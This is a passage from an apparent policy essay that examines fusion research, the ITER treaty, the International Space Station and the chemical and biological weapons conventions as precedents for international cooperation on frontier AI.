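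In April 1956 the Soviet leaders Nikita Khrushchev and Nikolai Bulganin visited Britain and brought Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet bomb programme. ITER's *60 years ago* describes the lecture Kurchatov gave to about 300 physicists at Harwell. He told them that the Soviet Union had been working on controlled fusion for six years, showed them equations and photographs, and admitted that many of the results still needed explaining.

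His audience already knew the physics, but they learned that Soviet scientists had been trying much the same methods as the British and Americans and had run into similar problems. This meant that Western secrecy wasn't protecting much of a lead.

Nobody has found a document that explains why Kurchatov spoke so openly. ITER suggests that he probably thought fusion would need more than one country's resources, and that he also enjoyed showing the British how advanced Soviet science was. The Soviet Union already had a hydrogen bomb, so he could share this research without giving up much military advantage.

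Western governments responded slowly. Three weeks after the lecture, the minister R. A. Butler told the House of Commons that it did not require Britain to release information any faster (Hansard, 1956). Some American officials suspected a trick to get secrets out of naive physicists. Minutes of the US Atomic Energy Commission from the mid-1950s show that even Western governments had trouble coordinating. Three commissioners outvoted their chairman, Lewis Strauss, and decided to approach Britain immediately about joint secrecy rules for fusion.

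The two governments opened their programmes in 1958, on the weekend before a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. The Soviet Union then declassified its research too. Richard Post, who led fusion research at Livermore, explained the move to openness in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*. By the late 1950s, he said, researchers recognised that the problem would be "long and difficult" and that everyone would benefit from sharing information. The difficulty had already become public at Harwell, which announced in January 1958 that its Zeta machine had probably produced fusion and had to withdraw the claim a few months later.

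The one exception to the US government's 1958 declassification was any fusion device with a weapons application, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Drawing Back the Curtain of Secrecy* (1999), a catalogue of declassification decisions.

### A British team in Moscow

Scientists still doubted each other's results after fusion research was published openly. At a conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, Soviet researchers announced that they had heated gas to about 10 million degrees and held it for 10 to 20 thousandths of a second in T-3, a tokamak. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold very hot gas away from its walls. According to slides by Chuyanov, a Soviet participant, Princeton's rival machine had never passed one million degrees or one thousandth of a second.

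The Soviet temperature measurements were indirect, so other explanations were possible. Lev Artsimovich, who led the Soviet research, invited scientists from Britain's Culham laboratory to Moscow to check the measurements. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, the Soviets wanted their numbers confirmed, and the British wanted a spectacular place to test a method they had been developing for five years.

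The British team fired a laser through the gas and measured the light that bounced off its electrons. Faster electrons spread the light over a wider range of colours, so the spread shows how hot they are. After months of work and trouble with vibrations from the machine's generators, the team got a clear result on 22 July 1969. Their paper, *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969), reported temperatures of up to about 10 million degrees.

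Other scientists had good reason to believe this. The team came from a rival bloc, brought its own instruments and used a more direct method. Its laboratory had nothing obvious to gain from showing that the Soviets were ahead. Chuyanov, who went to Culham in exchange for the British team, remembers the result as almost twice as good as the Soviet claim. The paper reports, with more restraint, that the new measurements agreed with earlier methods wherever they could be compared directly. According to Energy Encyclopedia's *Tokamak Invention*, laboratories around the world then switched quickly to tokamaks, the type of machine ITER's members are now building.

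The visit came almost twenty years before American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions. It shows that scientists from one bloc could bring their instruments into a laboratory in the other and settle a factual question. But Artsimovich wanted the visitors to find something. A visit to check that an AI developer had stopped a training run as promised would be much harder to arrange, and its result harder to believe, because the developer would want inspectors to find nothing and might have a reason to hide what it was doing.

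### From a design study to a treaty

In 1978 the Soviet Union proposed that the leading fusion programmes design a large tokamak together. Europe, Japan and the United States agreed, and the four worked on INTOR, the International Tokamak Reactor, for about ten years under the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most of the work took place in national laboratories, and small teams met in Vienna to compare results. No government had promised to build the machine, so each could take part at little risk. The study continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan worsened relations between the superpowers.

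Fusion then became politically useful. At their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on very little about weapons but called for wider international cooperation on fusion. The same four partners began designing ITER in 1988.

Congress had doubts about the cost and the science and cut off funding in 1998, and the United States left the project the following year. Europe, Japan and Russia carried on and redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much. President George W. Bush brought the United States back in 2003. China and South Korea joined that year, and India had joined by 2006.

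The members still had to choose between a site in France and one in Japan. Europe won in 2005, but it had to compensate Japan. According to the European Commission, Europe agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director-general and to let Japanese suppliers take over part of Europe's work, worth about 10 percent of the construction cost. Japan also got a larger share of the jobs than of the cost.

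### How the members share ITER

The seven members signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. They are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community. The treaty text appears with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006). The table gives the treaty's main rules and the division of construction costs.

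| Matter | What the members agreed |
|---|---|
| Construction costs | Europe pays almost half, and the other six split the rest equally |
| Form of payment | Mostly components that each member has built at home, plus staff and some cash |
| Voting | Unanimity on the total budget, the director-general and new members; otherwise, if there is no consensus, votes weighted by contribution |
| Scientific results | ITER publishes them after allowing time to protect inventions |
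| Inventions made for the project | Free licences for every member's public fusion research, and commercial licences on terms as good as any outsider gets |
| Use | Peaceful purposes only |
| Leaving | Possible after ten years, except for Europe as host, but the departing member still owes its share of the construction cost |

Paying in components lets every member's companies learn how to make the difficult parts. It also makes the members depend on each other, because the others can't easily finish the reactor if one stops delivering. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reports that Russia still has a role in ITER despite European sanctions, and that Brussels faces a dilemma over its reliance on Russian technology. None of the American AGI plans would make the partners depend on each other as much.

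The treaty requires less openness than the table may suggest. Members keep the technology they developed outside the project and can use it as they like. If a component contains a company's trade secrets, ITER may use them to build and repair the reactor, but other members get only a promise of "best efforts" to sell them a licence or the part. No member has to transfer anything its own export controls forbid. An AI agreement could borrow these rules, but a government could then comply while sharing almost nothing important, by classing its best models as controlled technology.

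### Rising costs and a late start

The members expected construction to cost about €5 billion when they signed the treaty. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* reports that the estimate had risen to around €15 billion by 2010, and its headline adds another €5 billion for the plan announced in 2024. According to Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global* (2026), the European Court of Auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion in October 2025. This figure can't easily be converted into a total for the project because each member builds its parts at its own prices.

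The members first planned to switch the reactor on in 2016, then postponed this to 2019, 2020 and later 2025. An independent review in 2014 found the project in "a malaise" and called for new management. Engineers later found defects in large components, and Nuclear Engineering International explains that keeping the 2025 date would have meant running a machine with known faults. Under the 2024 plan, research starts in 2034 and full-scale operation in 2039.

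The delay is somewhat smaller than these dates imply. ITER (2024) describes the abandoned 2025 start as a brief, low-energy test with little scientific value, whereas the machine will be much more complete in 2034. The older plan had the reactor using its full-power fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, from 2035, and that date has slipped by about four years since 2016.

Construction has gone better recently. In January, slides by the director-general (Barabaschi, 2026, *ITER*) showed the project slightly ahead of the 2024 schedule and getting about 15 percent more work for its money than planned. Workers installed the seventh of the reactor core's nine large modules in late November, and the last two should follow by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026).

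Some of ITER's delay comes from sharing the project among seven members. They make parts that must fit together within a few centimetres or less, and any one of them can block a change to the total budget. The delay is tolerable in fusion because the world doesn't need urgent decisions from ITER.

### Why governments were willing to share

Magnetic fusion had little military value, was far from working and cost more than any one government wanted to spend. Each of these explanations is well supported, but the military one has the best evidence, because the United States treated another kind of fusion very differently.

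In laser fusion, powerful lasers crush a tiny pellet of fuel, which involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb. Livermore worked on both laser and magnetic fusion. It showed its magnetic machines publicly in Geneva in 1958, but Physics Today's *Veil of secrecy is lifted from parts of Livermore's laser fusion program* (1994) reports that it kept important parts of its laser research secret until December 1993. By then, scientists in other countries were publishing similar work. The same government owned both programmes, and both might have led to power stations, so the link to weapons is the most likely reason for the difference in secrecy. The leading laser fusion machines are still national. In 2022 Livermore's became the first to produce more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel.

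A technology's military value depends on the alternatives. A working fusion reactor could still help a country make bomb material, which is partly why the ITER treaty bans military use. But by 1958 governments could already make plutonium in ordinary nuclear reactors, so a fusion machine that might not work for decades offered them very little extra.

Fusion was also so far from working that nobody gave up a likely win by publishing. This may be changing. Feore reports that on 2 December 2026 the European Commission set out plans to have rules and finance in place by 2034 for companies to build commercial fusion plants, hoping to give Europe an industrial advantage. ITER's members will probably share less as fusion gets closer to the market.

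Cost mattered most at the building stage. Scientists could exchange papers cheaply in 1958, but a power-producing reactor would cost billions of dollars. In 1986, a year after the Geneva summit, the US government finished a $372 million magnetic fusion machine at Livermore and shut it down before running it. The government had an obvious reason to look for partners, since it wouldn't pay to run its own machine.

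Government ownership also helped, because the British and American governments controlled nearly all the research and could open their programmes almost overnight in 1958. If AI companies held the equivalent secrets, a government would first have to persuade, pay or compel them to publish, which is a reasonable argument for nationalization. But the same governments had kept the research secret for most of the decade and opened it only after it had become less valuable to them.

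### Which of these conditions does frontier AI meet?

Frontier AI clearly does not meet the military condition, because the National Security Agency reportedly uses Mythos. Governments could perhaps still open the less sensitive research, as the United States did with magnetic fusion.

Frontier AI already works well enough for companies to sell it, and its developers expect large improvements soon. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it is a little more like fusion in 1958. But fusion scientists had just concluded that success was a long way off, while many AI researchers think superintelligence is close. A national AGI project that disappointed its sponsors might open up as fusion research did. If the project succeeded, its owners would have strong reasons to keep it secret, as happened with laser fusion.

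The United States and China have companies and investors willing to pay for frontier AI, so neither needs a partner to afford it. Britain, Japan, South Korea and most European countries would struggle to build a competitive frontier programme alone, so they have much the same reason to pool their money as ITER's members did. They would have to move faster, though, since the ITER treaty came 21 years after the Geneva summit.

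## How did rival space programmes come to build one station?

The International Space Station is a laboratory in orbit that the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and 11 European countries run together. Crews have lived on it continuously for more than 25 years. It grew out of the American and Soviet state programmes, which had competed in public for decades and each shared rockets and engineers with its own country's missile forces. The station is some evidence that a national project can become a shared one, but American and Soviet leaders had been discussing joint crewed flights since 1961, and the programmes merged only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

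### Thirty years of offers

President Kennedy proposed a joint Moon mission to Khrushchev in June 1961, a few weeks after the Soviet Union put the first human in space. According to Smithsonian Magazine (2025), Khrushchev reportedly said no, then "Why not?", and then that disarmament had to come first. Kennedy tried again at the United Nations in September 1963. Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko, who had turned down the Baruch Plan 17 years earlier, called the speech "very good", according to Smith's *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (1963). But his government never took up the offer. Some historians think Khrushchev saw it as a ploy to open up Soviet society.

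A joint Moon landing had opponents in Washington too. NASA's head, James Webb, told Kennedy that it was possible but "bristled" at his instructions, according to a historian quoted in another Smithsonian Magazine article. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* describes a backlash among Kennedy's own supporters in Congress. Kennedy told Webb to prepare proposals anyway. After Kennedy's death that November, Congress barred NASA from spending money on a joint landing without its consent. This supports the critics' claim that a project sold as a race is hard to share, though Soviet indifference alone would probably have stopped this one.

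The idea came back after the Americans won the race to the Moon in 1969. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, agreed to dock an American Apollo spacecraft with a Soviet Soyuz, and in July 1975 the two crews shook hands in orbit. Apollo's cabin held nearly pure oxygen at about a third of normal air pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air, so the engineers had to put an airlock between them. Engineers from the two countries also designed a new docking mechanism together, and twenty years later a later version of it joined the American Space Shuttle to the Russian station Mir.

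According to *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001), a NASA-funded study, the Nixon and Ford administrations meant Apollo–Soyuz to lead to further cooperation. In 1977 the two countries agreed to study Shuttle flights to a Soviet Salyut station and an international platform. The Carter administration dropped the plan over Soviet human rights abuses and the invasion of Afghanistan, and in 1982 the Reagan administration let the whole agreement on space cooperation lapse. Fusion researchers from the two countries kept working on a reactor design throughout those years, probably because their work drew far less attention.

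In July 1991 President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to exchange an astronaut and a cosmonaut. The Soviets also wanted the Shuttle to dock with Mir, but the Americans refused, reportedly because officials worried about security and the loss of technology. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, agreed to the docking in June 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The American president, the spacecraft and the proposal were the same, so the end of the rivalry most likely explains the change. Another difference was that Yeltsin had created a civilian space agency under Yuri Koptev in April 1992, which gave NASA a single civilian counterpart for the first time. The Soviet military had controlled most of the old programme, and one specialist whom Logsdon and Millar consulted called Koptev's takeover "a massive bureaucratic struggle".

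### The station Congress nearly cancelled

The United States had been planning its own station, which President Reagan announced in 1984 and later named Freedom. Canada, Japan and nine European countries joined in 1988, making it a national project with allies, a little like the coalition Amodei proposes for AI. By 1993 no part of it had flown, while Mir had been in orbit for seven years.

President Clinton's budget director, Leon Panetta, suggested cancelling the Freedom space station, but Clinton ordered a cheaper redesign instead. In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted 216 to 215 to keep the project, a narrow margin that lawmakers blamed on budget-cutting and more than a hundred new members, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). The American Institute of Physics's *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station* (1993) reports that in the same week the House voted 280 to 150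 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas.

Logsdon and Millar credit Russia's arrival with making the station politically safe, because a year later it survived by more than a hundred votes. Support did grow, but by less than that margin suggests. AIP (1994) compares the new margin of 123 votes with a margin of 24 in another 1993 vote, before Russia had joined. It also credits the redesign and cost-cutting for the larger margin.

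### The bargain of 1993

Russia suggested the merger. In March 1993 Koptev and the head of Energia, the company in charge of Russian human spaceflight, wrote to NASA that a joint station could save "billions of dollars". Russia was planning a successor to Mir but had little money to build it. Clinton wanted a dramatic way to support Yeltsin, who was fighting opponents in parliament to keep his job.

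A Russian company's deal with India held up the talks. The company had agreed to sell two rocket engines that used extremely cold fuel, along with the technology to make more. The United States said this broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier countries restrict exports that could help others build missiles, and it imposed sanctions. Russia, which had not joined the regime, replied that the engines were hard to convert into weapons. Indian scientists added that no country had ever used a liquid-hydrogen engine in a ballistic missile, according to India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face*.

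Yeltsin was reportedly willing to cancel the engine deal if the United States made up the lost revenue. The Americans answered that a role in the station and access to the satellite launch market were enough compensation, and then threatened wider sanctions. On 15 July Russia agreed to withhold the technology and follow the regime's rules, though it would still deliver the engines. The next day NASA signed an agreement to study a larger Russian role in the station.

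The two governments announced the full bargain on 2 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*, the United States promised Russia $400 million over four years for its services and let it launch more Western satellites. Russia formally promised not to sell missile technology to developing countries for military use. This promise suited Russia's space industry as well as Washington. Koptev had already told his parliament that American goodwill was worth about $600 million, and that cancelling the Indian deal would also remove a possible competitor.

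*U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, put NASA's purchases from Russia at nearly $650 million for fiscal years 1994 to 1997. The purchases were partly meant to keep Russian engineers busy. As the Soviet Union collapsed, American intelligence agencies had warned that dictatorships might hire its weapons experts. The two Russian companies with the most to gain from the station, Energia and Khrunichev, also built missile parts and military spacecraft.

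It's hard to tell how well this worked, since nobody had measured the effects directly when Logsdon and Millar consulted ten specialists in 2000. Most of the ten thought cooperation had made Russian space companies more careful about exports. Two noted that Washington had publicly accused hardly any of the station's main Russian contractors of serious violations. But a sceptic argued that Russian officials had exaggerated the danger of engineers leaving in order to get Western money, and another said that basic missile technology was fifty years old and easy to find. Several worried that the payments might also keep Russia's military industry alive.

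The 1993 bargain comes closest of the Cold War cases to what supporters of negotiating from strength hope for. The stronger country set conditions, the weaker one accepted them, and the two went on to run a station together. But American strength lay in money and markets. The Russians had far more recent experience of running a station, and NASA needed help with a project that Congress had nearly cancelled. In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would have clearly won the AI race and might not need comparable help from China.

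Washington's allies had little influence on the deal. The United States settled the main terms with Russia before formally consulting its partners in October 1993, which strained relations that years of redesigns had already damaged. The partners still invited Russia to join on 6 December, and it accepted ten days later. Allies in an American AI project might object to admitting a rival, but the station partners soon agreed to it.

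### One station, separately owned modules

The partners began with a trial. Between 1995 and 1998 the Shuttle docked with Mir nine times, and seven American astronauts lived there for months at a time, through a fire and a collision with a cargo ship. This gave the two agencies practice working together before they had to rely on each other for a whole station. The first module of the new station, launched in November 1998, was built by a Russian company but paid for and owned by the United States.

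The partners had signed a new agreement that January to replace the one from 1988. It took full effect only in March 2001, according to the U.S. State Department's *Space Station* (1998), by which time crews had been living on board for nearly five months.

The Russian lawyer Zhukov (1999) explains in *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* that the negotiators had to decide whether the station was legally one object or several. They chose several, so each partner registers the modules it provides, much as a country registers ships. Each partner also keeps jurisdiction over those modules and over its own citizens anywhere on board, according to the relevant article, as reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA. The European countries count as one partner and register their modules through the European Space Agency.

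Ownership follows the same lines. If an astronaut invents something in the Japanese laboratory, patent law treats the invention as made in Japan. The United States leads overall management, and any partner can leave with a year's notice. Partners also trade the use of what they own. Europe keeps 51 percent of the research space in its laboratory and gives most of the rest to NASA in return for electricity and other services.

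The station is therefore less jointly owned than it sounds. Each partner owns its own parts, which share systems such as power, whereas ITER's members are building one reactor through one organisation. An AI project on the station's model would let each country keep its own models and computers but make the whole system depend on everyone's parts. That would be difficult to arrange, because a country could copy a partner's software and then carry on without that partner, which it could not do with solar panels in orbit.

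### Why the station survived 2022

The station's shared systems became important after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American solar panels supply most of the station's electricity, while Russian engines have provided most of the thrust that keeps it in orbit. According to *Russia Agrees to ISS Operations, Seat-Swaps, Through 2030* (2026), on the news site SpacePolicyOnline, at least one American and one Russian must be on board at all times to operate the two halves.

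In July 2022 the head of Roscosmos, the Russian space agency, suggested that Russia would leave the station "after 2024". But NASA and Roscosmos also agreed that year to carry each other's crew members without payment, and in 2023 Russia agreed to stay through 2028, according to Digital Trends' *NASA confirms ISS will host cosmonauts through 2028*. Relations at the top were still cool, and the agencies' leaders had not met face to face for more than seven years when the head of Roscosmos visited the United States in the summer of 2025 (Isachenkov 2025, *Russia’s space chief visits Washington for first face-to-face talks*).

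In 2022, Europe ended its work with Russia on ExoMars, a joint Mars mission, while the space station partnership continued. The politics behind the two projects were much the same, but Europe could replace the Russian parts of the ExoMars rover, which was still on the ground. This suggests that the station partnership survived mainly because neither side could run the station alone.

The partners depend on each other but still argue about safety. A tunnel in the Russian segment has leaked air for years. In June 2026, five of the seven crew members sheltered in an American capsule while the other two prepared major repairs. Roscosmos then applied more sealant instead. NASA and Roscosmos still disagree about how serious the leak is, even though both have people on board.

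In July 2026 Russia agreed to keep operating the station through 2030, the year in which the partners plan to retire it. But a Senate committee approved a bill in March that would extend operations to 2032, according to *Senate Committee Clears New NASA Authorization Bill, Calls for Moon Base* (2026). *Low-Earth Orbit* (2026), from Congress's auditors at GAO, says NASA must assess in 2027 whether privately owned stations will be ready in time. NASA, which hopes to be one of many customers for these stations, asked companies for proposals in October, according to Houston Public Media's *NASA is decommissioning the ISS* (2026). The American successor to the joint station would then be private, with no Russian half to keep the two governments cooperating.

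### The exclusion of China

China has never been a partner in the station, though Chinese officials had expressed interest in joining. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China or on hosting official Chinese visitors without specific permission. Representative Frank Wolf, who wrote the ban, objected to Chinese spying and human rights abuses. Congress has kept renewing the ban, with an exception for contacts that officials certify as safe.

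China built its own station, Tiangong, and finished its three main modules in 2022. Russia had already helped China by then. One of Logsdon and Millar's specialists said in 2000 that the Shenzhou, the spacecraft that carries Chinese crews, was "clearly an upgrade" of the Soyuz. So while the United States was paying the Russian space industry partly to stop it from spreading its skills, some of those skills went to China.

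The ban did not keep China out of orbit, and it left NASA with fewer contacts in the Chinese programme. It may have protected some American technology, and there is no way to know whether an invitation would have led to a joint station. But the United States merged its programme with Russia's after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and excluded China while it was rising. China's position in AI is much closer to its position in space in 2011 than to Russia's in 1993.

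### How the station compares with ITER

The table compares the conditions in which governments agreed to share the station and ITER.

| | Space station | ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low for the station itself, high for the rockets and missile skills behind it | Low |
| State of the rivalry | The Soviet Union had collapsed two years before Russia joined | The superpowers were still rivals, though relations were improving, when joint design work began in 1988 |
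| Cost pressure | The House came within one vote of cancelling Freedom, and Russia could not afford a new station | A commercial-scale experiment cost more than any member wanted to pay |
| Who led | The United States | No single country, though Europe is the host and pays almost half |
| What the partners share | Crews, services and research space, with separately owned modules | One reactor, its results and licences for inventions |

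ITER is better evidence than the space station that rivals can start sharing before one of them has lost. But in 1988 its members were only designing a machine, and they signed the treaty to build it long after the Cold War had ended. Russia was already flying the most advanced hardware of its kind, so the station's partners could start using it together within two years. In both cases the countries were short of money for the project, and neither project threatened anyone's security.

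### The projects that nobody pooled

People looking for precedents for shared AI find the station and ITER because both exist, but joint projects that never happened are much easier to overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that governments had run 40 large competing technology programmes and two had become joint projects. Someone who studied only those two would conclude that competition usually leads to sharing, when it had done so in one case out of twenty.

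Spaceflight history includes some of the missing cases. Before the Soviet collapse, the United States and the Soviet Union seriously discussed at least four joint projects: a Moon landing, Apollo–Soyuz, Shuttle flights to a Salyut station, and a Shuttle docking with Mir. Only Apollo–Soyuz flew before the collapse. It lasted a few days and left both national programmes unchanged.

The Super Collider met the same two conditions as the station and ITER, since it had little military value and cost more than Congress wanted to pay. Washington looked for foreign partners but raised little money, and Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, while NASA was working out the details of the merger with Russia. A government that can't afford a project may give it up. The station had extra support because Clinton wanted to help Yeltsin.

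The United States and Russia merged only part of their space programmes. They pooled their work on a crewed laboratory, but each kept control of its own spy satellites and nuclear missiles. The 1993 agreement also tightened export controls, because Russia had to promise to sell less missile technology. A similar US–China deal might create a joint laboratory for AI safety or medicine and tighten export rules, while leaving each country in control of its own most powerful models.

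## Were technologies in private hands easier to regulate internationally?

Private companies made most of the West's industrial chemicals, including the gases that damaged the ozone layer, and governments agreed on treaties that bound those companies. Governments also banned biological weapons, but that ban has never had inspectors. Governments themselves ran the nuclear weapons and space programmes and most of the early fusion research, so those cases can't show how treaties work when companies hold the technology.

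### How inspectors got into private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in April 1997. Members may not develop, make, keep or use chemical weapons, and must destroy any they have. Checking this is difficult because, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), nearly all the chemicals used to make the weapons also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, is a solvent in ballpoint ink and an ingredient of mustard gas. Satellite images can't show which product a factory is making, so inspectors have to go inside. The United States alone had roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants, with about a third of the world's capacity.

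Companies report their output to their government, which passes the figures to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). OPCW inspectors then visit some of the plants. The strictest rules cover the weapons agents themselves, which have little or no commercial use. The table gives the rules for the chemicals that companies make in large quantities.

| Kind of chemical | Commercial use | Yearly output that opens a plant to inspection | Notice | Longest routine visit |
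|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible weapons agents and important ingredients | Low to moderate | 10 kg to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Old agents, such as phosgene, and other ingredients | High | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Most other organic chemicals | High | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site on the other's territory, listed or not. The host can limit what inspectors see, for instance by covering equipment, as long as it addresses the suspicion. No government demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

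### Why chemical companies supported the treaty

American chemical companies had not always favoured a ban. Some made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned its use. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment traces the industry's change of mind to the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and Agent Orange showed companies how badly military work could damage their reputation.

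The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 percent of American chemical capacity, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. Its members no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also wanted to help write the rules rather than accept someone else's, and they knew that opposing a ban on poison gas would look terrible.

In 1989 companies with about 95 percent of the world's chemical capacity sent representatives to a conference in Canberra with the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention. An industry group then met regularly with the diplomats in Geneva and helped shape the inspection procedures. The group tested the treaty in seven full trial inspections at chemical plants, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC*. Companies won the right to help prepare agreements that set out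 in advance what inspectors could see at their plants.

In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspection than the negotiators had planned. They wanted random visits to every plant in the world that could make chemical weapons or their ingredients, not only to those already making suspect chemicals. The US government liked the idea at first, then realised that it would expose some sensitive military sites, and negotiated a narrower definition. Some developing countries also wanted narrower rules, to protect their young chemical industries. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, shielding military secrets was a much greater problem in the talks than shielding commercial ones.

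On this point, private owners were willing to accept more inspection than their government was. They were partly acting out of self-interest, since most plants making the suspect chemicals were in the West, and wider coverage would send inspectors to their competitors too.

### The fight over ratification

The treaty also gave companies a commercial reason to want their country to join. Members had to restrict trade with countries that stayed out, and from April 2000 they could not trade the more sensitive chemicals with them at all, according to the US government's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*. The industry estimated that $600 million a year in American sales was at risk, and the White House repeated that figure in a fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective* (FAS).

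The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that companies might be supporting the treaty in the hope of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. At a Senate hearing in April 1997, published as *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the association's president, Frederick Webber, called such charges "shameful" and said the industry had long supported strict export controls. A Commerce Department official testified that the treaty would not oblige the United States to relax its controls on Iran or Libya.

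The companies did not all agree. The president of Sterling Chemicals had sent the committee a letter with many objections about paperwork and trade secrets, but Webber pointed out that another senior figure at Sterling had just signed the industry's letter of support. Kathleen Bailey, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, gave the most serious warning about spying. In a trial at a rocket-propellant plant, investigators had used soil and water samples from outside the buildings to work out classified details of what the plant was making. Her best example concerned a military secret, but similar trials at two commercial plants had also revealed some details of their processes.

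Process Engineering's *Chemical weapons ban in force* reports that the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. But a treaty binds governments, not companies, so Congress still had to pass a law requiring American plants to admit inspectors, which took until October 1998. The law let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. These exceptions considerably weakened the American example, and the national security exception had nothing to do with protecting companies.

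### What the chemical treaty achieved

Eight governments declared chemical weapons stockpiles, and since 1997 they have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of agent in them, according to NACWC, India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States destroyed the last declared weapon in Kentucky in July 2023, eleven years after its extended deadline. An undated InDepthNews article, *All stakeholders have a role to play in ridding the world*, reports that the OPCW had also carried out 4,232 industry inspections in more than 80 countries. The government weapons took longer to deal with than the private plants, though destroying old nerve gas safely is far harder than opening a factory to inspectors.

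Known violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention have come mainly from governments. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists documented uses of chemical weapons in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and Britain. Islamic State carried out the attacks in Iraq, but investigators traced several of the attacks in Syria to its armed forces. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, declared some of its weapons, and hid others until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

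By March 2026, inspectors had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems in Syria's declarations, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Syria's new government has given them access, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs. In February, five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died from a frog toxin, which would count as a chemical weapon regardless of how the poisoners obtained it.

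This record suggests that routine visits to private plants were not the hardest part of the treaty to carry out. It doesn't prove that companies are more honest than governments, because few companies have any reason to make nerve gas, whereas a government at war may have one.

### A secret Soviet programme under the biological weapons ban

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials doubted they were much use to a country with nuclear weapons. This made a treaty easier to reach. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975 with no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union opposed inspections, and Western governments thought biology was too hard to check and the weapons not useful enough to justify holding up a ban. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the veto that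 Baruch had refused to accept still applies.

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and then broke it. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to do civilian medical and farming research but developed germs for weapons. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that it had existed.

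The Soviet state could have closed all these laboratories with an order, but its control also made it easier to disguise a weapons programme as civilian science. Inspectors might have deterred such deception or at least made it harder, but the size of that effect is unknown.

### Why the United States rejected inspections for biology

Governments began negotiating a protocol in 1995 to add declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and declined to keep negotiating on the same basis, and the talks collapsed, as Whitehair and Brugger reported at the time. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, explained the decision in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He often mentioned company secrets and national security in the same sentence, although they were separate problems.

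Even innocent facts about a plant could be commercially valuable. Its capacity can reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment can show why it is efficient. The draft let companies hide such things, but Mahley feared that a company that did so would look guilty. The Arms Control Association thought the confidentiality rules would spare the United States any undue burden. American drug companies opposed routine visits under the protocol. But their trade association and the biotechnology industry's had both supported the chemical treaty in 1997, so the two industries did not object to all foreign inspection.

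The government's own secrets came from its research on defending against biological attack. Mahley said the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme that any country in the talks had described, and therefore the most to lose. A complete account of these defences might show an attacker where they were weak. Some defensive work also looks a lot like weapons work. Six weeks after Mahley spoke, newspaper reporters revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and copied part of a Soviet germ bomb to study the threat. Officials called these projects defensive, but foreign inspectors might well have disagreed.

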